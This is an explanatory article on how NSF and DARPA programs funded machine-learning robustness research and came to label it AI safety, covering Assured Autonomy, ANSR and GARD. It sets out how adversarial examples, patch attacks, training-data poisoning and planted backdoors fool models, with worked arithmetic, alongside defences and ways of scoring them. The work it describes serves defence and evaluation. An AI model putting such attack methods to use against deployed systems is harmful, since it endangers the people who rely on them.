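# How US federal research funding brought robustness research under the name of AI safety

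## Who paid for machine-learning robustness research before safety was a funding category?

Machine-learning robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, either by chance or because somebody altered them on purpose. US federal agencies have paid universities to study it for about a decade, but have repeatedly changed what they call it. In 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields of science, paid for it as cybersecurity. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for closely related work as assurance, meaning evidence that a system meets its safety and correctness requirements, and then as defence against deception. By 2023 the NSF had a program with "safe" in its title, and more recently the two agencies have jointly described such work as a matter of national security. Much of the technical content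 carried over from one label to the next, and it is unclear whether the money changed the research or only its description.

### What the researchers were working on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* likens such inputs to optical illusions and mentions a picture of a rifle that an algorithm identifies as a turtle. (The famous experiment ran the other way: in 2017 a group of MIT students 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from nearly every angle.)

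Small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because they add up. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, sums the results, and answers "cat" when the total is above zero. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, hardly anyone could see the difference, but the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Any cat picture that scored below 1 is now classified as "not a cat". Deep networks are not simple sums, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that these networks behave enough like sums for the same arithmetic to work, and the attack based on that argument worked.

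Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions in use, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a model trained to spot pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital does worse at another with different scanners and patients. Distribution shift and adversarial attacks both involve unfamiliar inputs, but they call for different guarantees. Good average performance in the new conditions may be enough when the shift happens by chance, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who picks the worst case. The abstract of NSF award 2442716, as copied on the grant-search site FindGrants, makes the same distinction, saying that models can fail "under minor shifts in data distribution" and that adversaries make the failures worse.

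Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. At each step an algorithm searches for the small change that most damages the network's answer, then trains the network on the changed input with the correct label. For a handwritten 7, that means finding the smudged 7 that the network is likeliest to label a 1, and training on it as a 7. In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that solve

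$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where x is the input, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the limit on the size of the change, and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT, who put the method in this form in 2017, tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network got about 95% of clean photographs right and under 4% of attacked ones. After adversarial training the figures were about 87% and 46%. So the defence helped enormously, cost some accuracy on clean images, and still failed on more than half of the attacked ones.

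Formal verification tries to prove how a model will behave instead of relying on test scores. Suppose a tiny model computes 2a − b and raises an alarm when the result is above zero. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the result is 0.8. If each input can be off by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no change within that limit can stop the alarm. A verifier does this for an entire network, layer by layer. Large networks are hard to verify because quick estimates of the range get looser with each layer and exact calculation takes too long. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had about 300 hidden units, which was large for the time.

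### How the agencies buy research

A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who usually serves for a few years and designs the program around one problem. The agency then publishes a call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. The call typically divides the work into technical areas and phases and sets metrics, often numerical targets, for each phase. Teams bid, and DARPA signs contracts or similar agreements with the winners. At the end of a phase, it can drop teams that missed their targets. A university that wants the money has to accept the program manager's definition of the problem. GARD, DARPA's 2019 program on attacks that deceive AI, followed this model.

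The NSF leaves the problem more open. Its solicitations, or calls for proposals, list topics, and researchers propose their own projects. NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2017) describes the procedure at the time. A program officer sent each proposal to outside scientists, usually three to ten, who reviewed it individually, as a panel, or both. They judged its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The program officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to a division director. Researchers who won grants had to submit annual reports but had no numerical targets to meet. The agency received about 55,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000.

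Labels matter most in the broader impacts section of a grant proposal, where applicants have to explain what good their mathematics would do. An applicant can honestly describe the same theorem as making cars safer or as protecting against hackers.

The NSF can reject a proposal before review if it doesn't follow the wording of the call. In 2017 the agency required titles in this program to begin with a fixed string (for the largest grants, "SaTC: CORE: Frontier:") and asked applicants to pick a primary topic from a list of 24, which program officers used to choose the panel. It returned proposals without review for problems with budgets, page limits and missing sections, among other things. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2018) extended this penalty to keywords. The project summary now had to end with one to three keywords from a fixed list of 21, and the project description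 had to include a section that explained the project's relevance to the program and justified the keywords. The NSF returned without review any proposal missing either the keywords or this section. Monmouth University warns its researchers that the NSF returns any proposal, in any program, that is not responsive to the call.

NSF has since loosened parts of this procedure. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that it cut the minimum number of external reviewers from three to two. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from COSSA, an association of social science societies, adds that panels became optional on 15 December 2025. NSF says the two criteria still apply. In Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026), its chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, says the agency wants to cut its solicitations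 from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, partly to spare applicants the time they spend working out "which of our pigeonholes they fit into".

### Robustness as cybersecurity

In 2017, robustness research fell under Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, the NSF's cybersecurity program. NSF's *Toward More Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2017) puts the program at about $75 million and about 830 active grants. Its purpose, according to that year's NSF call for proposals, was to defend cyberspace "against harmful actions by determined adversaries". The NSF asked applicants to describe their threat model (who the attacker is and what the attacker can do) where appropriate, and discouraged projects that were mainly about inventing new attacks.

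None of the 24 topics was machine learning. The closest was data science, by which the NSF mostly meant data analysis as a tool for defenders. The intrusion detection topic included attacks on "datasets" and "algorithms" in a list that ranged from networks to sensors. The topics were only examples, so a researcher who wanted to protect a neural network from altered images could apply, but would have had to explain why the work was cybersecurity.

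The 2017 call invited "Frontier" projects of $5 million to $10 million and promised only one or two awards. Patrick McDaniel, a computer scientist at Penn State, won one, and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning opened in October 2018. Penn State put the grant at $9.98 million over five years. UC San Diego reported that the award headed a $78.2 million portfolio of more than 225 new projects, which makes it about an eighth of the total. UC San Diego also put the number of universities in the consortium at seven, but its announcement and the center's own poster name only six: Penn State, Stanford, Virginia, Wisconsin, and the Berkeley and San Diego campuses of the University of California.

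The goal of Penn State's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, according to its award abstract, was "scientific understanding of the risks inherent to machine learning", along with tools to manage and mitigate them. The investigators divided the work by type of attack. One part would defend finished models against adversarial inputs, with formally grounded measurements of how robust the defences are and a study of what attacks cost the attacker. Another would address attackers who corrupt the training data. The rest concerned abuse, including generative models that produce fake content and the theft of a model by someone who can only interact with it. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning also promised, on its poster, algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees", which is the goal of formal verification.

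Every part of that plan presupposes somebody hostile. Distribution shift does not come up in the abstract, and neither does the word "safety".

The word "safe" does appear in the publicity. McDaniel told Penn State that the team wanted "a new science of safe machine learning". He meant safe from attackers, so that the technologies "cannot be exploited in ways that will hurt the people who use them". The NSF program had also used the word, asking for research supporting a "safe, secure, resilient, and trustworthy cyberspace". So in 2018 researchers could already call a security project a safety project without changing any experiments, though people in AI safety would not have recognised that meaning of safety as theirs.

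The team probably adopted little of its security language to suit the funder. McDaniel, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley were security researchers long before the Center, and "attack", "defence" and "adversary" were ordinary words in papers on adversarial examples. The program already used the same vocabulary, which is a good reason for researchers in the field to have sought money there.

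The timing also suggests that the category followed the research. The 2018 keyword list had no entry for machine learning. In the 2019 call for its cybersecurity program, the NSF renamed the data science topic "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and extended it to the "robustness and risks of the methods themselves". Its examples were data poisoning (corrupting training data) and "adversarial instances", another name for adversarial examples. By then the Center had held its grant for about a year.

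This evidence shows where the largest award came from and how the calls for proposals changed, but it is not a count of grants. Work on distribution shift could also have been funded through the NSF's regular artificial-intelligence program, called Robust Intelligence, and in 2017 DARPA had started Assured Autonomy, its program on assurance for systems that learn. But the NSF funded research on robustness against attackers mainly through cybersecurity.

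### What "AI safety" meant at the time

In those years, people who used the phrase "AI safety" mostly meant preventing unintended harm by AI systems, which for some of them included the loss of human control over machines more capable than people. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues brought the idea into mainstream machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five research problems about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. One of the five was robustness to distributional shift. The paper listed security, meaning what a malicious adversary could do to a machine-learning system, separately among related topics.

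## Where did the phrase "safe learning-enabled systems" come from?

In August 2017, about a year after *Concrete Problems* appeared, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a federal program devoted to robustness against accidents. In the headline of its announcement, DARPA (2017) promised to guarantee the "Safety of Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems". The NSF used almost the same words five and a half years later, when it named its safety program Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The NSF's call for proposals does not credit DARPA with the phrase, so the case for a connection depends on how the two agencies defined their terms and on the researchers they both funded.

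### What DARPA meant by "learning-enabled"

Sandeep Neema, who managed the program, had come to DARPA from Vanderbilt University, where he worked on tools for designing cyber-physical systems. In these machines, such as drones, insulin pumps and cars with electronic brakes, software controls something physical.

The web page for DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* program defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while working in a changing environment. A neural network that finds lane markings in a camera image qualifies, but a hand-written rule that applies the brakes below a certain distance does not. DARPA deliberately kept the definition broad to cover image classifiers, controllers that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and learned models of how a vehicle moves. A learning-enabled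 cyber-physical system has at least one such component, so an otherwise conventional truck with a single learned camera module counts as one.

DARPA called its goal continual assurance. Engineers would provisionally establish a system's safety and correctness while designing it, then keep monitoring and updating that judgement as the system and its surroundings changed. A 2016 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already said that designers should establish trust at design time and deal with variations at run time, according to Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems*.

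### Why older certification failed

Engineers traditionally earned approval for a safety-critical machine by following strict standards during development and then testing the result. In the 2017 announcement, Neema objected that these standards were for machines with a human in control and assumed that a system does not "learn and evolve" once people are using it. If a network keeps learning after approval, the version in use is no longer the one that was approved.

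Freezing the network after training would solve that problem, but a harder one would remain. Collins Aerospace, which led one of the program's teams, explained that civil aviation rules require engineers to specify a component's correct behaviour completely and verify it before anyone operates it. Engineers can do this for an electronic brake pedal by specifying how much braking force a given pressure must produce, and within how many milliseconds. But nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, every image that contains a pedestrian. Neema (2017) similarly said in *Assured Autonomy*, his briefing for prospective bidders, that engineers could provide assurance for brakes that a driver controls through a wire, but not for brakes that a camera and a trained network control.

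Driving the vehicle until its accident record proved it safe would take too long, according to a 2016 calculation that Neema cited, by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. Traffic accidents in the US killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death before its makers could say, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that it was 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for 100 cars driving around the clock. Strictly, the count would also restart each time the network was retrained.

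Simulation is much cheaper than driving, but DARPA argued that it gave "very little confidence" about rare, disastrous events. A simulator contains only the hazards its programmers thought of.

### How the method works

The program's method starts from an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The argument breaks a main claim, such as "the aircraft stays on the taxiway", into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Aviation and other industries used such arguments before machine learning. Neema wanted to add evidence that holds only under stated conditions, and software that checks whether those conditions still hold while the system runs.

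Collins and its partners applied this to an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates from the images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The numbers below are invented, but the steps come from the program.

Suppose an aircraft's wheels stay on the pavement as long as it is within 8 metres of the centreline. At design time, engineers prove that the controller keeps it within 3 metres, provided the network's estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. They then test the network on thousands of real and simulated images and find that the error stays below 2 metres whenever the images resemble the training data, which is mostly clear daylight. Neema called this conditional evidence. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the aircraft will stay near the centreline in fog.

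A monitor can compare each new image with the training data and raise an alarm if the image is too unfamiliar. Other monitors can check the network's output, for example to catch an estimate that jumps from 1 metre left to 6 metres right between two frames. Others check the aircraft's state, such as its position on the runway. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the last two kinds.

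When fog sets off the alarm, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes. Engineers can check this part with school physics. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 2.5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking, for a total of 15 metres. If it never points more than 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts sideways by at most 15 × sin 10°, or about 2.6 metres. It started no more than 3 metres off centre, so it stops within 5.6 metres of the centreline, with its wheels still on the pavement.

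The assurance case changes with the conditions. In clear weather, the top claim depends on the steering proof. In fog, the evidence that the network's estimates are accurate no longer applies, so the claim depends on the fallback instead. DARPA wanted software that could re-evaluate the argument while the machine was running, which Neema called dynamic assurance.

I find this approach appealing because nobody has to prove that the network is right about every image.

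Safety then depends on the monitors, though, and Collins itself asked whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network they guard. They clearly can for the brakes, but deciding whether an image is "unfamiliar" is much harder, and if a detector misses the fog, the aircraft keeps steering by bad estimates. False alarms are also a problem. If the camera takes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in a thousand, the aircraft stops about every 100 seconds, and Collins's requirements included avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway. The problem is harder in flight, because the aircraft cannot simply stop.

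### What the program asked for and who did the work

DARPA posted the call two days after the announcement, with proposals due in October, according to HigherGov's contract-tracking page *Assured Autonomy* (2017). Neema divided the work into four technical areas: tools for designing and verifying systems, monitors and safer learning algorithms, dynamic assurance cases, and vehicles to test everything on. Teams that supplied the vehicles could not win awards in the other areas, so no team would test its own tools. DARPA planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months.

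Bidders for the first three areas had to describe at least one example problem, the metrics they would use and the milestones they would reach by the end of each phase. Neema gave the following example targets and asked bidders to propose similar ones.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the system that the tools can verify | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in that system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
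| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, as a fraction of the starting level | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

Neema put the starting level at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so the last row implies a very ambitious eventual target of 10 to 100.

His example vehicle was an uncrewed ship that would first learn to recognise other vessels and follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. By the last phase it would trail a vessel that was trying to get away, and "safety" meant not hitting anything during the chase.

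Companies led several of the teams, often with university partners. Collins worked with Stanford, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, a research non-profit. Galois, a software company, worked with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin, according to its *Providing Safety and Verification for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It planned to build verification into training, so that the finished network would be provably correct in specified respects. SRI, a non-profit research institute, received $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. It developed a set of methods called TrinityAI that addressed resilience to adversarial attacks, among other things, so DARPA was paying for some defences against attackers under the name of assurance.

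The largest award here with a public figure went to HRL Laboratories, a corporate research lab in California. HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* records 34 offers and a $9.96 million contract in May 2018, which later grew to $12.6 million. The contract was worth more than the NSF's five-year grant to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning.

### What the demonstrations showed

The first phase ended with demonstrations of air, land and underwater systems, although the aircraft stayed on the ground. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes all of them.

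Teams from Berkeley, Collins and the engineering contractor SGT worked with Boeing on the taxiing problem, first in a flight simulator and then on a small test aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the assurance software detected it and found a route around it. When the testers obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The Berkeley team also contributed VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing learned components against formal specifications. Collins separately showed that its monitors intervened when the team simulated a defect in the learned component.

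HRL worked with an Army research center on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. Its researchers first calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use, then confirmed in simulation that those circumstances led to unsafe behaviour, and finally put their software on the real vehicle. A learned component sorted the points from a laser scanner into "ground" and "not ground" so that the vehicle could follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. DARPA said the team had verified the component against "mathematical correctness properties" but did not say which ones.

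Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected seafloor equipment without a map of the area. It needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and it combined what would normally be several missions into one. DARPA reported that this "significantly" reduced the time and energy required.

DARPA gave no error rates, false alarm rates or trial counts for any of these tests, so outsiders cannot compare the results with Neema's targets. The underwater result is mostly about efficiency, and finishing sooner is not evidence that the monitors would catch a dangerous mistake. The aircraft tests are more convincing because the testers interfered with the camera and the monitors responded correctly, but they show only that the method worked in the cases the teams tried. Neema said that "important work" remained before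 anyone could deploy the technology.

### How the program ended and what came next

The program was originally scheduled to run until spring 2022. In May 2022, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's testing office, still listed it, with William Martin as its lead. HRL's contract was due to end that month but was extended to September 2024.

By 2021 the program had put its tools online in the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), a controlled-access website with verification tools, simulators and example designs. The website of Harsh Vardhan, who worked on the program at Vanderbilt under Janos Sztipanovits, lists a 2021 paper on finding rare failures in learned controllers and a 2022 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

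Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credited the program with advancing formal methods and the monitoring of systems in operation. They warned that the remaining gaps would stay unclear until researchers worked out how the new methods fit into ordinary systems engineering. They also said no framework existed for comparing how thorough or effective the techniques were.

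DARPA gave its own assessment of Assured Autonomy in June 2022, in the call for a successor program. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) lists the earlier program's results as background: verification tools, monitors with recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It then gives two reasons why these were not enough. First, the tools had become good at finding defects in learned components, but the only way to repair a defect was to retrain the network, which might not remove it or help the network generalise. Second, the fallback kept a vehicle safe, but a brittle network would trigger it so often that the vehicle could not finish its mission, as with the taxiing aircraft that stops every 100 seconds.

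ANSR's proposed remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations or short programs that people can read and check. Training would alternate between adjusting the network to fit the data and searching for a compact set of rules that reproduces the same data. DARPA hoped the combined system would generalise better because the rules could include physics and other background knowledge. DARPA cited one system that had learned its behaviour as a small, verifiable program and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment.

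The document explicitly traces ANSR back to Assured Autonomy, and the staffing also shows the connection. Neema was ANSR's program manager at its launch, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. By September 2023, when DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected teams, Alvaro Velasquez held the job.

ANSR's planned demonstration was a reconnaissance mission over a dense city. The system would carry an "effects payload", which in military usage usually means a weapon, and a human would supervise the payload's release. DARPA called the system "safety and mission-critical" and wanted strong guarantees that it would avoid collisions and complete its mission. Many people who worried about AI safety in 2022 used the word "safety" for very different concerns, and would have regarded an armed autonomous system as part of the problem.

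### How the phrase reached the NSF

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a learning-enabled system as one that "has embedded machine learning components". This is DARPA's definition without the requirement that the system control something physical, so the NSF extended the term beyond vehicles to medicine, finance and criminal justice, and to large general-purpose models.

Other similarities are weaker evidence. Michael Littman, then a division director at the NSF, told Federal News Network that the agency wanted software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt" to its data. That is close to continual assurance, but anyone thinking about systems that keep learning could have had the same idea. By 2023 "learning-enabled" was also common in the research literature, so the NSF's staff could have picked it up without reading a DARPA document.

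The links between people are stronger. The NSF had funded cyber-physical systems long before the safety program, and from 2018 it ran Formal Methods in the Field, which paired verification researchers with people who built systems. Of the four program officers on the safety call, David Corman had helped run the cyber-physical systems program, Anindya Banerjee had worked on Formal Methods in the Field, and Pavithra Prabhakar was a researcher in the verification of cyber-physical systems. They would have known DARPA's vocabulary from their own fields.

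The researchers also shared a website, the Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization, an online community that the NSF funded and Vanderbilt ran. It carried the July 2017 notice inviting bidders to a briefing on Assured Autonomy (DARPA, 2017), and the program's tools portal later ran on its services.

Some researchers received funding from both DARPA and NSF. In 2019, Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer, Rajeev Alur, George Pappas and Insup Lee at Penn published Verisig, a method that rewrites certain neural networks as differential equations so that existing tools for physical systems can check a network together with the vehicle it steers. They acknowledged DARPA's support. In December 2023, Mallon reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Pappas and his colleague Nikolai Matni had won one of the first NSF safety grants.

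Alur later organised a 2025 workshop for the NSF program's investigators. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett, Kress-Gazit and colleagues, 2025), says that the safety of autonomous systems "was the catalyst" for the NSF program and that most of its investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. It does not say that DARPA's program inspired the NSF's. The NSF most likely got the phrase from this community, which had been using it for years when the NSF wrote its call.

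That community had not seen its work as AI safety. Ellis and colleagues treated AI safety as a neighbouring field, one of several sources of techniques for developing a system, and complained that its researchers studied agents in artificial environments rather than physical robots. The NSF combined the two fields under one title, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that already funded AI safety research.

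The NSF also excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries. Neema's stated goal, by contrast, had been to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments", and under ANSR, being trustworthy included robustness to adversarial changes. A team that had built monitors for DARPA to detect both fog and a tampered camera feed could propose the fog research to the NSF, but would have had to find another funder for the tampering research.

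## What did DARPA's program on deceived AI pay for?

DARPA had a separate program on deliberate attempts to fool machine-learning systems, called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA announced it in February 2019 and funded it until 2024. GARD paid for theory about why models are so easy to fool, for defences, and for a shared set of tests for those defences. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD from just before the work began, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems* that it was the largest project of its kind he knew of.

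### Why DARPA wanted new defences

DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the usual example of the problem, in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Hava Siegelmann, who managed the program at its launch, said engineers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". She left DARPA before the teams started, and Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over.

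Attackers were winning at the time. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied mainly on hiding the information that attack algorithms use to search for damaging changes, and the three researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and raises the possibility that defending a model is harder than attacking it.

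DARPA thought adversarial training was the most promising defence so far, but objected that it was slow and protected a model only against the kind of change it had trained on. The toy cat classifier from earlier shows why the second objection matters. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 lowered its total by 1. A sticker that covers only 200 pixels, but changes each by up to 1, can lower the total by 200 × 1 × 0.01 = 2. Training against the faint change to every pixel doesn't guarantee protection against the sticker, even though the sticker leaves 98% of the picture unchanged.

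So DARPA asked for defences against whole categories of attack, and refused to fund research that dealt with only one specific attack.

### How DARPA organised the work

DARPA funded theoretical work to explain what makes a model vulnerable and to calculate how well a defence can do against an attacker with a given amount of knowledge and computing power. Other teams built the defences, and another group built the testbed, software that runs the same attacks against everybody's defences. As in Assured Autonomy, no organisation could work on both the defences and the means of testing them.

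Every defence team had to work on defences for still images, using datasets about as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Each team also had to cover audio, video or both. Teams could defend finished models, defend against people who corrupt the training data, or do both.

The tests varied how much the attacker knew:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights.
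- In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers.
- In a blind attack, the attacker can't even do that, so they typically fool a similar model of their own and hope the same input works on the target.

DARPA also wanted at least one physical-world test in each phase. Most researchers had altered image files directly, and a defence that protects the file doesn't protect against a sticker on a real sign.

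The program had three phases over 48 months. The first lasted 12 months and used one camera or microphone at a time. One of its audio tasks required a model to tell apart 20 speakers with the same language and accent. The second phase lasted 18 months and added multiple sensors, combinations of attacks, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. The third phase, also 18 months long, was to mix different kinds of sensor, allow defences that adapt while they run, and give the attacker full knowledge of the model.

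Two of DARPA's restrictions affected the results. The agency would not fund work on robustness to random noise, whereas the NSF's safety program later refused to fund work on robustness to adversaries. DARPA also told teams not to invent new attacks, because the program would use only published ones.

### How DARPA scored a defence

DARPA built its two main measures from four accuracy figures:

- N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
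- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, such as adversarial training, as the baseline.
- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence wins back:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence with the existing one:

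$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of images right normally and 10% under attack. Adversarial training raises the second figure to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The attack cost 80 points and the new defence recovered 40 of them, so the DFOM is 40/80 = 0.5. The baseline recovered 30 points, so the DIBD is 40/30 = 1.33. These were DARPA's goals, with the DFOM first:

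| Type of input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The new defence in the example narrowly passes phase 1 for images. To pass phase 2, it would need to get more than 70% of the attacked images right.

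The Phase 3 goal for images was a DIBD above 3, which no defence could reach in the example because it would require more than 10 + 3 × 30 = 100% accuracy. A new defence's DIBD is its own DFOM divided by the baseline's. The baseline in the example has a DFOM of 30/80 = 0.375, so even a perfect defence, with a DFOM of 1, gets a DIBD of only 2.67. The image goal was therefore reachable only where the existing defence recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy. It would have been out of reach with Mądry's CIFAR-10 results as the baseline, because adversarial training recovered about 46% of the loss there. For sound and video, the existing defence had to recover less than 1%. DARPA may have expected that, since it noted that nobody had published any physical audio attacks or defences.

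Neither measure includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defence that gets 50% of attacked images right scores the same whether it gets 90% or 55% of normal images right. DARPA said it would also consider other factors, including the cost of computing and various kinds of error.

A bigger problem is that M depends on how good the attack is. If somebody finds a better attack and M falls from 50% to 15%, the DFOM falls from 0.5 to 0.06, although the defence has not changed. DARPA warned that a simpler figure, N − M, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". For instance, if an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 80% and a defence raises it to 82%, N − M is 8 points, which makes the defence look good, but the DFOM is 0.2. The DFOM can still mislead when an attack works well on the undefended model and badly on the defended one for reasons a better attacker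 could get around.

The call is also unclear about how consistently a defence had to perform. Scores vary from one sample of inputs to the next, and DARPA said the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the results. That could mean nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or that only the best tenth had to.

### Who got the money

Draper put the number of partners at about 15. Universities did most of the work, particularly on algorithms, while companies did most of the testing.

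The University of Southern California received $4.86 million for a project on learning robust representations, the largest university award here with a public figure (HigherGov, *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020009*). The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small computer science institute, received $3.09 million (HigherGov, *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020003*), and the University of Maryland received $3.08 million (HigherGov, *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020007*). The three awards total about $11 million.

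DARPA initially gave the Toyota institute $174,000 and Maryland $186,000 for a one-year base period, and added the rest of the money later. All three agreements ran into 2024, so DARPA apparently kept these teams through every phase.

Intel was the prime contractor on another team, with Georgia Tech as its partner, and described the award only as "multimillion-dollar". The two worked on object detectors, which find and label the things in an image or video. They used what Intel called spatial, temporal and semantic coherence, because an attack often produces a scene that doesn't make sense. If a detector finds a stop sign, then a bird, then a stop sign in three consecutive video frames, something is probably wrong with the middle frame.

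At Maryland, Tom Goldstein led a team of six faculty members on a project called "Repelling Evasion and Poisoning Attacks: A Principled Way Forward", according to the University of Maryland's *Associate Perotto Professor Tom Goldstein receives $3.2 M DARPA Award*. Evasion means fooling a trained model, and poisoning means corrupting its training data. One aim was to build defences that work in tests and come with a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed.

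### What the teams produced

Some of the theory was discouraging. Avrim Blum and colleagues, who acknowledged the Toyota institute's GARD agreement, studied randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network classify each one, and takes the majority answer. If the vote is lopsided enough, one can prove that no small change to the original image would alter the result. This works when the limit is on the total size of the change, but Blum and colleagues showed in 2020 that it runs into trouble when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, because the noise must then grow with the square root of the number of pixels. An image with four times as many pixels needs about twice as much noise in each one, and in large photographs the noise eventually hides the picture.

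That result is useful because it can save other researchers years of looking for a better kind of noise, but it isn't a defence.

GARD supported a practical defence against adversarial patches that Jiang Liu, Rama Chellappa and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Maryland published in 2022. A patch, like the sticker in the earlier example, is a small area that the attacker can change as much as they like. The researchers trained a network to mark the pixels that look like part of a patch, filled in the gaps in the marked shape, and blacked out the whole area before the object detector saw the image. The method held up in the researchers' own tests against attackers who knew how it worked, but it would do little about faint changes spread over the whole picture.

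The tools probably reached more people than any single defence. DARPA (2021) announced in December of that year that Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had released four of them:

- Armory, the testbed, runs known attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions. Draper said it was for people who test and evaluate AI systems, including ones they bought from somebody else.
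- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences for developers. It existed before GARD, which paid to improve it.
- APRICOT is a dataset for testing defences against physical patches. MITRE researchers built it from more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.
- Google's self-study repository contains defences that Google knew to be broken, which DARPA called "test dummies". Researchers practise on them by finding out what is wrong.

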